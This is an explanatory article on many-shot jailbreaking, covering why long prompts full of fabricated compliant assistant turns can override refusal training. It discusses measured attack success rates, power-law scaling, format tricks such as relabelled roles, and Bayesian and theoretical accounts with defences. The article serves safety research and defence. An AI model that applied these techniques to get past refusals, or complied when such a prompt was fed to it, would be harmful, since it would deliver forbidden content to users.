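# Why long prompts can override refusal training in language models

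## Refusal training and the effect of long prompts

Large language models are programs that predict text. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. The resulting tendency to decline is the model's refusal disposition. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that gets a harmful answer despite that training.

In many-shot jailbreaking, a prompt contains a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by one more harmful request. A safety-trained model will usually still refuse after a handful of examples. In 2024, researchers, many of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the leading models of the time often complied after a few hundred. The longer prompt doesn't change the model itself, and researchers disagree about why it can override refusal training.

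### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages of turning such a predictor into an assistant.

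In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, including some material from later stages. A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert gives a pretrained Llama model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. A model with further training supplies the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

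In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers. The model learns the question-and-answer format, and it also learns to refuse if the set pairs harmful questions with refusals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows supervised fine-tuning. People compare responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Recent models go through additional reinforcement learning. OpenAI says in its notes on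 GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer.

Developers commonly penalise a model during RLHF for moving too far from its starting point, and they measure the distance as a KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average log-ratio under P. For example, a model might refuse a request with probability 0.5 before training (Q) and 0.9 after it (P), and comply otherwise. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.51 nats.

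Researchers disagree about how much these later stages change the pretrained model. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert rejects this, arguing that reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of computation and improves results on reasoning tests. Refusal training can make a harmful answer very unlikely but not impossible, because a language model gives every possible continuation some probability.

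Chat models receive text with markers that assign each passage to a role, usually system, user or assistant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) notes that a model learns in training to treat these roles differently. Text in the user role may contain anything, including insults and harmful requests, while text in the assistant role normally resembles the model's own output and follows the rules. A prompt that repeatedly shows the assistant breaking those rules is therefore unlike most of the model's training data.

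### The context window and in-context learning

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical window in early 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay. By April 2024, some windows held 1,000,000 tokens or more. A third-party listing, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), also gives 1,000,000 tokens for that model.

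Developers lengthened the context window because models can learn from the text in it. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains pairs of English words and their French translations, the model will translate the next English word into French without being told to (Ackerman and Panickssery). Each worked example in a prompt is called a shot. Users rely on in-context learning for translation, summarising, arithmetic and many tasks that developers didn't plan for.

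Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability with harmful examples. Researchers measure its effect in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of test requests that the model answers harmfully, usually as judged by another language model. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular response, so a lower value means a more likely response. A probability of 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats.

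The success rate is easier to interpret, but it stays at zero while the model refuses every time. The NLL can show that a harmful answer has become a thousand times more likely even if the answer is still too rare to appear in any sample. But the NLL of a long answer is a sum over its tokens, so it can be high even when each token is likely. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an NLL of 10.5 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 38,000. The model may therefore have a fair chance of giving a harmful answer with a different wording even when the NLL of one exact wording is high.

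### What researchers measured in 2024

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used three kinds of test on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which were current in 2023. The first used requests that providers' usage policies forbid. The second used yes-or-no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy. The third used innocent questions, with examples in the prompt of an assistant insulting the user, and an insulting reply counted as a success.

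Most of the detailed work was on Claude 2.0. The paper reports that the method did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The table shows how the percentage of harmful responses to the forbidden requests changed between those two points, as judged by a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
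|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

"Consistently" overstates the result for the violent category, where the model still gave no harmful answer to most requests at 205 shots. The number of shots needed to produce an effect also varied by task. About 8 shots pushed the rate of insults past 50% but barely changed the rate of harmful answers to the forbidden requests. Across the forbidden requests as a whole, that rate showed no plateau with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, although in the discrimination category it rose only three points between 128 and 205 shots, after rising 31 between 64 and 128.

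Around 128 shots were enough to overcome the training of all five models on the psychopathy questions. A separate group within the team then repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 had been among the most robust models tested on HarmBench, and the best earlier method had succeeded on 2% of requests. Prompts with 128 shots succeeded on 31%.

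These effects are large and appear in models from four companies. But Anil and colleagues gave no error bars and ran most of the experiments on proprietary models and data, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. The results are also dated, since Anthropic announced safeguards against the method when it published them, and none of the five models is near the frontier today.

### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted the NLL of harmful responses against the number of shots n, the points followed a power law:

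NLL = C n^(-a) + K

In an invented example, a short harmful answer has C = 8, a = 0.5 and K = 0. With one shot, its NLL is 8, a probability of 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL, so it falls to 2 (14%) with 16 shots, 1 (37%) with 64 and 0.5 (61%) with 256.

C sets the starting level. If training doubles C to 16, the model needs 256 shots instead of 64 to reach an NLL of 1. This delays the decline, but the curve still falls at the same proportional rate.

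The exponent a determines how quickly more shots lower the NLL. If C stays at 8 and a drops from 0.5 to 0.25, reaching an NLL of 1 requires 4,096 shots. If a drops to zero, more shots have no effect.

K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows. If K = 1, the probability of this answer stays below 37%, however long the prompt is.

When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, with intercept log C and slope -a. Adding one unit to the intercept multiplies the number of shots needed by e^(1/a), or about 7.4 when a = 0.5. But the largest context windows grew about 250-fold between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024, and at the same value of a, a prompt 250 times as long cancels a 16-fold rise in C. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting remedy has to lower a or raise K, but reported that further safety training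 mainly raised the intercept.

The formula fails at zero shots, because n^(-a) is infinite when n is zero, while a model's NLL without any shots is finite. In an appendix, the paper replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version gives a finite value at zero shots and fits small numbers of shots better. The paper acknowledges that the extra parameter might account for some of the improvement.

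Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law relation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, with prompts of up to 48 shots. The replication is not fully independent because Panickssery worked on both papers, but it used a publicly available model from another company. The two teams disagree on whether fine-tuning can flatten the slope.

### Harmless tasks, model size and prompt format

Anil and colleagues found curves of the same shape on harmless tasks. They tested six sets of ordinary questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers fell as a power law as the prompt included more examples. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, developers may find it hard to block many-shot jailbreaking without damaging in-context learning.

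The comparison is loose because the harmless tasks ran on the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0, while the harmful ones ran on the finished product. Power laws are also easy to produce. The same paper describes a toy model in which one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, averages a summary of each shot. As n grows, an average over n random examples approaches a fixed value, and the expected success rate then approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Nothing in the toy model is specific to harm or refusal, so a good fit to a power law cannot show by itself which explanation of the effect is right.

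The team also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster in context and needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful response. Anthropic called this particularly concerning because larger models are potentially the most harmful. This pattern is not universal. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changed only the level of the curve, not the exponent, fitted two harmless tasks accurately but failed on the psychopathy questions.

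On the insult test, the researchers changed the prompt format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. The altered formats seemed, if anything, to make harmful responses more likely, and the researchers suggest this was because safety training had covered the standard format but not these. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of arbitrary labels came to resemble those of the usual user and assistant labels, so the model was inferring each speaker's role from the prompt.

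### Four explanations

Anil and colleagues described the curve and hoped that others would develop a theory to predict it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that harmful examples shift the model's internal representation of the final request away from a region associated with refusal, and that this shift depends on the number of shots. There are four broader possible explanations for why a prompt can override refusal training.

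- In the Bayesian account, training gives the model a prior (an initial weight) in favour of refusing, and each shot is evidence for complying, which eventually outweighs it.
- Behaviour Expectation Bounds are a set of theorems that treat the model's output as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components and conclude, under certain assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the mixture gives some probability.
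- In the persona account, the model continues the speech of a character, and the examples change which character that is.
- In the shallow-alignment account, safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, so a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely bypasses most of what the training did.

What a developer should do depends on which account is right. If the Bayesian account is right, more of the usual training strengthens the prior, so overriding it takes a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt can still supply the evidence to do so. The theorems imply that only removing the behaviour from the model altogether would guarantee against it at every prompt length. If the persona account is right, developers should favour training that makes the assistant's character harder to displace. If alignment is shallow, the remedy is deeper training, which teaches the model to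 return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply.

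## The Bayesian account, in which training sets a prior and the prompt supplies evidence

Bayesian inference is a rule for weighing competing hypotheses using evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, called its prior. After an observation, the rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

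In the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, the hypotheses describe the kind of text in the prompt, such as a conversation with an assistant that refuses harmful requests or with one that complies. The idea comes from earlier work on in-context learning in general.

### Inferring a hidden concept from examples

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) examined why GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt, even though nobody trained it to do so and ordinary documents rarely look like such prompts. For example, if a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

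Their answer is that a model predicts text better if it can work out what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its concept. The examples in a prompt share a concept, and a model that infers it can complete the last example:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

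The sum runs over all concepts, and the last factor is the posterior. If the posterior concentrates on one concept as examples accumulate, the model appears to learn a new task, although it has only selected a concept it already had.

To test this, the team generated artificial text from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. Each of the five had its own transition probabilities and served as one concept. The team generated 1,000 documents, each from one of the five models, for a total of about 10 million tokens. They then trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's large language models) and LSTMs (an older type) to predict this text, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples.

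Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with the length of each one. Extra examples made no difference when the training text came from a single concept. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained every possible transition at random, and when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training text.

Xie and colleagues also proved that as the number of examples in a prompt grows without limit, the model's most likely answer converges on the correct one if each example carries more evidence than noise. The noise comes from the jumps between examples, which are improbable under every concept. The evidence is the KL divergence between the predictions of the correct concept and those of another concept, added up over the tokens of an example. Longer examples carry more evidence per jump, which fits the measured rise in accuracy.

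The proof applies to an ideal predictor of artificial text and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. The paper also discusses tests by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra that compare small transformers with exact Bayesian calculations, and concludes that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks. This is a much weaker claim than saying that chat models do so in conversation.

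### The two-hypothesis case

To apply the idea to refusals, take two hypotheses, "comply" and "refuse", about the assistant in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each:

P(comply | prompt) = P(comply) × P(prompt | comply) / P(prompt)

P(refuse | prompt) = P(refuse) × P(prompt | refuse) / P(prompt)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(prompt) and leaves the posterior odds:

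P(comply | prompt) / P(refuse | prompt) = [P(comply) / P(refuse)] × [P(prompt | comply) / P(prompt | refuse)]

If the shots are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of the whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its shots. Logarithms turn products into sums, so:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(shot | comply) / P(shot | refuse)]

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one shot. The prior odds are the odds before the model reads any shots, and the hypotheses are equally likely when the log posterior odds reach zero.

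Suppose that the prior odds of "comply" are one in a million, or -13.8 nats, and that each shot adds 0.5 nats because it is about 1.65 times as probable under "comply" as under "refuse". After 20 shots, the log odds are -3.8 and the probability of "comply" is only about 2%. The log odds reach zero at 13.8/0.5 = 27.6 shots, so "comply" becomes more probable than "refuse" at the 28th shot. After 36 shots, its probability is above 98%. A developer who tested this model with up to 20 shots would see little sign that longer prompts could override its refusal training.

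If further safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion (-20.7 nats), the crossover moves to 42 shots. An attacker can offset each further thousandfold cut by adding about 14 more examples. A long enough prompt can therefore overcome any prior above zero. Behaviour Expectation Bounds extend this conclusion to a wider class of prompts.

A constant 0.5 nats per shot is a simplification. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to model how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes on traits such as psychopathy, but lets the evidence grow more slowly than the number of shots.

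### What safety training could change

Training could change more than the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula with separate terms for the prior, the likelihoods and the rate of updating. The likelihoods are the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to particular answers, and they represent what the model knows about each behaviour. The rate of updating determines how much of the available evidence the model uses. With two hypotheses, the formula implies:

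log posterior odds = log prior odds + r × n × log(p₁/p₂)

Here n is the number of shots, r is the rate of updating, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a harmful answer under "comply" and "refuse".

For example, let p₁ be 0.9 and p₂ be 0.0001. An ideal learner, with r = 1, gains log(9,000) = 9.1 nats from each shot. It would overcome prior odds of one in a million after two shots, but Anil and colleagues found that five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0. To describe a model like that, the equation needs a much smaller prior, a refusing hypothesis that gives harmful answers a higher probability, or a rate well below 1. A rate of 0.055 brings the evidence back to 0.5 nats per shot. The table starts from that case and changes one term at a time.

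| Change | Evidence per shot (nats) | Shots to crossover | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 28 | 90% |
| Prior odds cut a thousandfold | 0.50 | 42 | 90% |
| p₁ cut from 0.9 to 0.09 | 0.37 | 37 | 9% |
| Rate of updating halved | 0.25 | 56 | 90% |

A stronger prior delays the crossover but does not prevent it. Bigelow and colleagues made a similar change by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs. Steering towards a trait produced the same rise with fewer shots, and steering away from it required more. They interpret this as a change in the prior, because the vector shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

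Changing the likelihoods lowers the maximum probability of the harmful answer. In the table's example, that probability is at most 9% even when the model is certain that the assistant complies. This raises the floor of the power law, because the answer's NLL can't drop below 2.4 nats. If p₁ fell all the way to p₂, the shots would provide no evidence. The model would then have lost the ability to give the answer, perhaps along with related knowledge that has harmless uses.

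Halving the rate at which the model updates doubles the number of shots needed to override the prior, however strong that prior is. A rate of zero would make the model immune to any number of shots, but it would also end in-context learning, unless training could lower the rate for harmful behaviour alone.

### What the account assumes

The derivation assumes a fixed set of hypotheses, so a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model already represents. This held in the artificial data of Xie and colleagues, but large models are more flexible. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an invented task, mapping sports to animals, and vegetables to sports, which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly. The post suggests models may build new concepts from familiar parts. If so, the set of hypotheses is much larger than the list of behaviours seen in training, and deleting one behaviour from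 it may be difficult.

The example with 28 and 42 shots also leaves out a third hypothesis, that the prompt is a text in which an assistant complies many times and then refuses. The shots are exactly as probable under this hypothesis as under "comply", so no number of them can distinguish the two, and only the prior can make one more probable than the other. Training on long prompts that end in a refusal could therefore, at least in principle, protect a model at every prompt length by making the third hypothesis more probable than "comply". This possibility makes the Bayesian account less pessimistic than it first appears.

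The sum also treats every shot as independent evidence, but a near copy of an earlier shot should add little new information. A sum is also the same in any order, yet when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, a small transformer's accuracy varied by 10–40%. The simple sum is therefore only an approximation. The order effect does not rule out Bayesian inference, because reordering changes the jumps between examples and so changes the probability of the prompt.

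The account also assumes that the model's updates nearly match Bayes' rule. In the experiments on artificial text, an LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the largest transformer but reached 96% accuracy on prompts, against the transformer's 85%. Two ideal predictors of the same text would have scored equally, so at least one of these networks was not ideal.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models update on evidence. A model saw which of three flights a user chose in each round and had to recommend a flight in the next. Without further training, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance, or one time in three. Fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised agreement to 84%, and the order of the earlier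 rounds made no significant difference. Fine-tuning on the user's actual choices instead raised it only to 69%. A model can therefore learn to update well, but pretraining does not guarantee it. However, the flight task requires a model to estimate preferences over four numerical features, which is presumably much harder than noticing that an assistant keeps complying.

### The rival account: gradient descent in the forward pass

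Developers train networks by gradient descent. They calculate how the error on some examples depends on each weight, then adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. According to the main rival to the Bayesian account, a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its prompt during the forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into a prediction. The stored weights stay the same, but the model behaves as though it had been fine-tuned on the prompt.

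von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed this for linear regression, where the task is to predict y from x with a matrix of weights W. One step of gradient descent on N examples changes W by

ΔW = -(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ - yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the size of the step and the bracket is the error on one example. The team found settings for a single attention layer that give the same prediction as this step. When they trained such layers on regression problems, the layers arrived at the same solution or one very close to it. The result depends on linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax function that standard transformers use to weight earlier tokens. The paper itself expects to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

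Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the restriction to linear attention. They proved that a transformer block with a prompt gives the same output as one without the prompt whose weights have been changed in the layer after attention. The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row of numbers. As the prompt grows, the changed weights follow a path that looks like gradient descent. But they concede that any series of added updates can take this form, so the equivalence alone does not show that the model is reducing a meaningful error. The experiments used linear functions, and a follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), leaves models trained on language to future work.

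*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the theory does not describe real language models. The settings found by von Oswald and colleagues require some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, a far higher share than in LLaMA-7B. Ordinary gradient descent also averages over all its examples, so their order has no effect, whereas the model's predictions change with the order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) answers the objection about order, but not the one about weights, by pointing out that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time.

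More recent evidence suggests that whether in-context learning resembles gradient descent depends on the architecture. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applied real gradient steps to models as they processed a document. Models with softmax attention improved their loss by 5–20% and did better than the same kind of model with the full text in its context. Hybrid models with linear attention improved by less than 1%, which the paper attributes to their internal state already doing the adapting. If so, implicit gradient descent describes linear attention better than softmax attention, where real gradient steps improve on reading the text alone. The experiment measured text prediction, not refusals.

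### Where the two accounts disagree about refusals

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can be compatible, because a network could use gradient descent to approximate the prediction that Bayesian inference would give for a prompt. Their usual versions still lead to different expectations about refusals.

On the Bayesian account, a prompt cannot produce behaviour that the model has never learned or has lost, because it can only select among hypotheses the model already has. If in-context learning instead works like fine-tuning, a long enough series of examples could teach the behaviour afresh, so removing it from the model would give less protection.

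The accounts also differ on whether the answers in the examples have to match the questions. The Stanford post describes an experiment with 12 models on 26 sets of ordinary questions. Replacing the correct answers with random ones barely reduced accuracy, while replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences reduced it by up to 16 points. Random answers would ruin ordinary supervised learning, but they are less of a problem for Bayesian inference because the topic and format of the examples still indicate the task. By the same reasoning, under the Bayesian account a prompt could weaken refusals through its general character, even if its individual answers are poor. A model that was in effect fine-tuning itself on those answers should learn much less from them.

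*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies the gradient-descent account directly to refusals. It treats harmful shots as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning and predicts that adding one example of a refusal can counteract many of them. According to the paper, safety training has gathered refusals into a small region of the model's internal states, so a refusal example has a large, focused effect. The defence places this example after the harmful request and substantially reduces attack success. However, the mathematical argument is an approximation for small updates, and it relies on the equivalence of Dherin and colleagues, including the weakness they concede. It also assumes that a refusal example has an unusually strong effect.

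In the simple Bayesian sum, a refusal worth 0.5 nats cancels one harmful shot. After 60 harmful shots in the earlier example, the log odds are +16.2 nats, and a single refusal would have to be about 11 million times as probable under "refuse" as under "comply" to bring them back to zero. A ratio that large is possible if a complying assistant almost never refuses, so the success of the defence does not refute the Bayesian account. A better test would move the refusal to different places in the prompt, because its position can matter a great deal if the model updates step by step but makes no difference to a sum of independent evidence.

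### Can any result be fitted with the right prior?

Critics can object that the Bayesian account can fit any outcome if the prior is chosen after seeing the result. If a model complies after 10 shots, its prior against complying was weak. If it complies only after 500, that prior was strong, and if it never complies, the prior probability of compliance was zero.

Researchers can test the Bayesian account by fitting the prior to short prompts and checking its predictions for longer ones. Suppose a researcher estimates the log odds of compliance at -11.8 nats after 4 shots and -9.8 after 8. If each shot supplies the same amount of evidence, the prior is -13.8 nats and the evidence is 0.5 nats per shot, so compliance should become more likely than refusal at 28 shots. If the model still refuses after 60 shots, this version of the account is wrong. A version in which later shots count for less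 has an extra parameter, so it needs a third measurement before it predicts anything.

Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind on artificial text. They fitted their formula to the first 5% of each curve, and it predicted the rest more accurately than three non-Bayesian formulas did. They had generated the training text in equal parts from five hidden Markov models, so the fitted priors should have been about equal, and they were, though with some noise. Bigelow and colleagues tested their predictions on steering strengths left out of the fit, not on longer prompts, so their results are a less direct answer to the objection.

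Even accurate predictions would not settle how the model works, because a formula with no Bayesian basis may fit equally well. Arora and colleagues found this with real language models, and they do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids choosing a prior by using a martingale test, which checks for a property that Bayesian predictions should have under any prior.

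## Behaviour Expectation Bounds and the claim that any possible behaviour can be elicited

Behaviour Expectation Bounds turn the Bayesian account's reasoning about priors and evidence into theorems. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has even a slight tendency to behave badly, some prompt will make the bad behaviour dominate. They concluded that safety training which weakens a behaviour without removing it cannot protect against every prompt. Without those assumptions, the popular summary of the result, that any behaviour with a nonzero probability can be elicited, is false.

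### A behaviour score and a split into two components

The framework starts with a function B that gives each sentence a score between -1 and +1 for one kind of behaviour. On a scale of politeness, for example, an insult might score -0.9 and a friendly greeting +0.8. The model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the sentences it might write next, weighted by their probabilities:

B(model | prompt) = Σ P(sentence | prompt) × B(sentence)

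If refusals score +1 and harmful answers -1, a model that refuses 99% of the time has an expectation of 0.98.

Wolf and colleagues then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

P = α P_bad + (1 - α) P_good

The motivation for this is that the training data combines polite, toxic and many other sources. A distribution learned from such data is a mixture whose parts can be sorted into two groups, and three numbers describe the split.

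- α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. It plays the part of the prior.
- β measures how clearly text reveals which component produced it. If someone draws a passage from the bad component one sentence at a time, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must, on average, exceed β at every point. Each sentence then supplies more than β nats of evidence for the bad component on average.
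- γ is a negative number that limits how well the bad component can behave. Its expected score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

If a model has such a split, Theorem 1 states that some prompt brings its behaviour expectation below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. The prompt needs no more than this number of sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

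The proof has three steps. The first calculates how a prompt s changes the mixture that produces the model's next sentence, giving the bad component a new weight w. As in the two-hypothesis case, the new log odds of the bad component are its prior log odds plus the evidence from the prompt, log [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)].

The second step is to construct the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. Each sentence adds more than β to the evidence on average, so a prompt of n sentences provides more than nβ on average. At least one such prompt must provide at least the average amount, and for that prompt P_good(s)/P_bad(s) is below e^(-nβ).

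The third step uses the weights to bound the model's expected behaviour score. Since all scores lie between -1 and +1, the whole model's expected score differs from the bad component's by at most 2(1 - w), where w is the bad component's weight. 1 - w is at most (1/α) × P_good(s)/P_bad(s). When the prompt is as long as the theorem requires, that ratio is below αε/4, so the difference is below ε/2. The bad component's expected score is at most γ, so the model's is below γ + ε.

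The bound on prompt length is small because it depends on α only through its logarithm. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 nats per sentence for β. With ε = 0.1, the other two logarithms add 3.7. The bound is then (18 + 3.7)/5, or about 4.3 sentences, at the lower ends of both ranges and (30 + 3.7)/20, or about 1.7, at the upper ends. The highest bound, from 30 and 5, is about 6.7 sentences, even though the bad component then starts with a weight of about one in 10 trillion.

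The table follows the first case, assuming that the bad component always scores -1, the good one always scores +1, and each sentence supplies exactly 5 nats.

| Sentences | Log odds of the bad component | Its weight | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -18 | 0.0000015% | +1.00 |
| 2 | -8 | 0.03% | +1.00 |
| 3 | -3 | 4.7% | +0.91 |
| 4 | +2 | 88% | -0.76 |
| 5 | +7 | 99.9% | -1.00 |

Nearly all of the change happens within two sentences.

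### Why measured attacks needed far more text

Anil and colleagues needed 256 shots, rather than seven sentences, to make Claude 2.0 comply consistently. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt that works, because such a prompt might exist without anyone having found it. But a theory in which seven sentences are enough explains little about an attack that takes hundreds of examples, unless the numbers for refusals are very different.

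A smaller α is an unlikely reason, because at 5 nats per shot, a bound of 256 shots would require α to be about 10^-554. A smaller β is more plausible. With log 1/α at 18, the same bound corresponds to 0.085 nats per shot, about a sixtieth of the lowest estimate. Attackers write their own examples or take them from another model, and such text probably separates the components less well than text drawn from the bad component.

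Each additional sentence may also provide less evidence as the prompt grows. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues replace the constant β with a divergence that can shrink in proportion to 1/n^η after n sentences, where η is at least 0 and below 1. The total evidence still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still exists, but its length is no longer proportional to log 1/α.

With decay alone, the bound stays well below the length of the measured attacks. If the first sentence supplies 5 nats, the bound rises from 4.3 sentences to 8 when η is 0.5, and to 14 when η is 0.75. Combining decay with a weaker start has a much larger effect. If the first shot supplies 1 nat and η is 0.5, the model needs 134 shots, which is in the range Anil and colleagues measured. Those values are invented, and other pairs would fit equally well. If the evidence shrinks faster than 1/n, its total approaches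 a ceiling, and the proof no longer guarantees that any prompt is long enough.

### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n sampling

Three further theorems cover common safeguards. They show that each safeguard lengthens the prompt an attacker needs without making the attack impossible.

A developer can place a system prompt in front of the user's text, telling the model to behave well. In the framework, this text is evidence for the good component, which the attacker must outweigh. Theorem 2 finds that a system prompt of m sentences adds at most

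(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

sentences to the bound. Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence from each sentence of the system prompt, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With the paper's estimates for agreeableness (β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35) and δ = 0.1, a system prompt of ten sentences adds about 20. The theorem needs extra assumptions, including that a bad sentence is always more probable under the bad component, whatever comes before it.

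In a conversation, the model's own replies make the attack harder. Early replies probably come from the good component, and each one becomes part of the prompt for the next turn, so a refusal in the first turn makes a refusal in the second more likely. According to Theorem 3, the attacker can still succeed with a limited amount of text per turn, but needs extra text in total, roughly in proportion to the length of the replies. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids the need for this extra text because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation in advance.

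Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the best behaviour score. A bad response gets through only if all n come from the bad component, which happens with probability w^n. The attacker must therefore reduce the remaining weight, 1 - w, by a further factor of about n. By Theorem 4, this takes (log n)/β additional sentences. With β = 5, choosing the best of 1,000 responses takes a thousand times the computation but forces the attacker to add only 1.4 sentences.

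### The experiment on Llama 2 13B chat

Wolf and colleagues looked for these dynamics in Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Nobody knows how to extract a true bad component from a model, so they built a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the model on statements that showed an undesirable behaviour. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They report results for agreeableness and anti-immigration views, neither of which involves refusing a harmful request.

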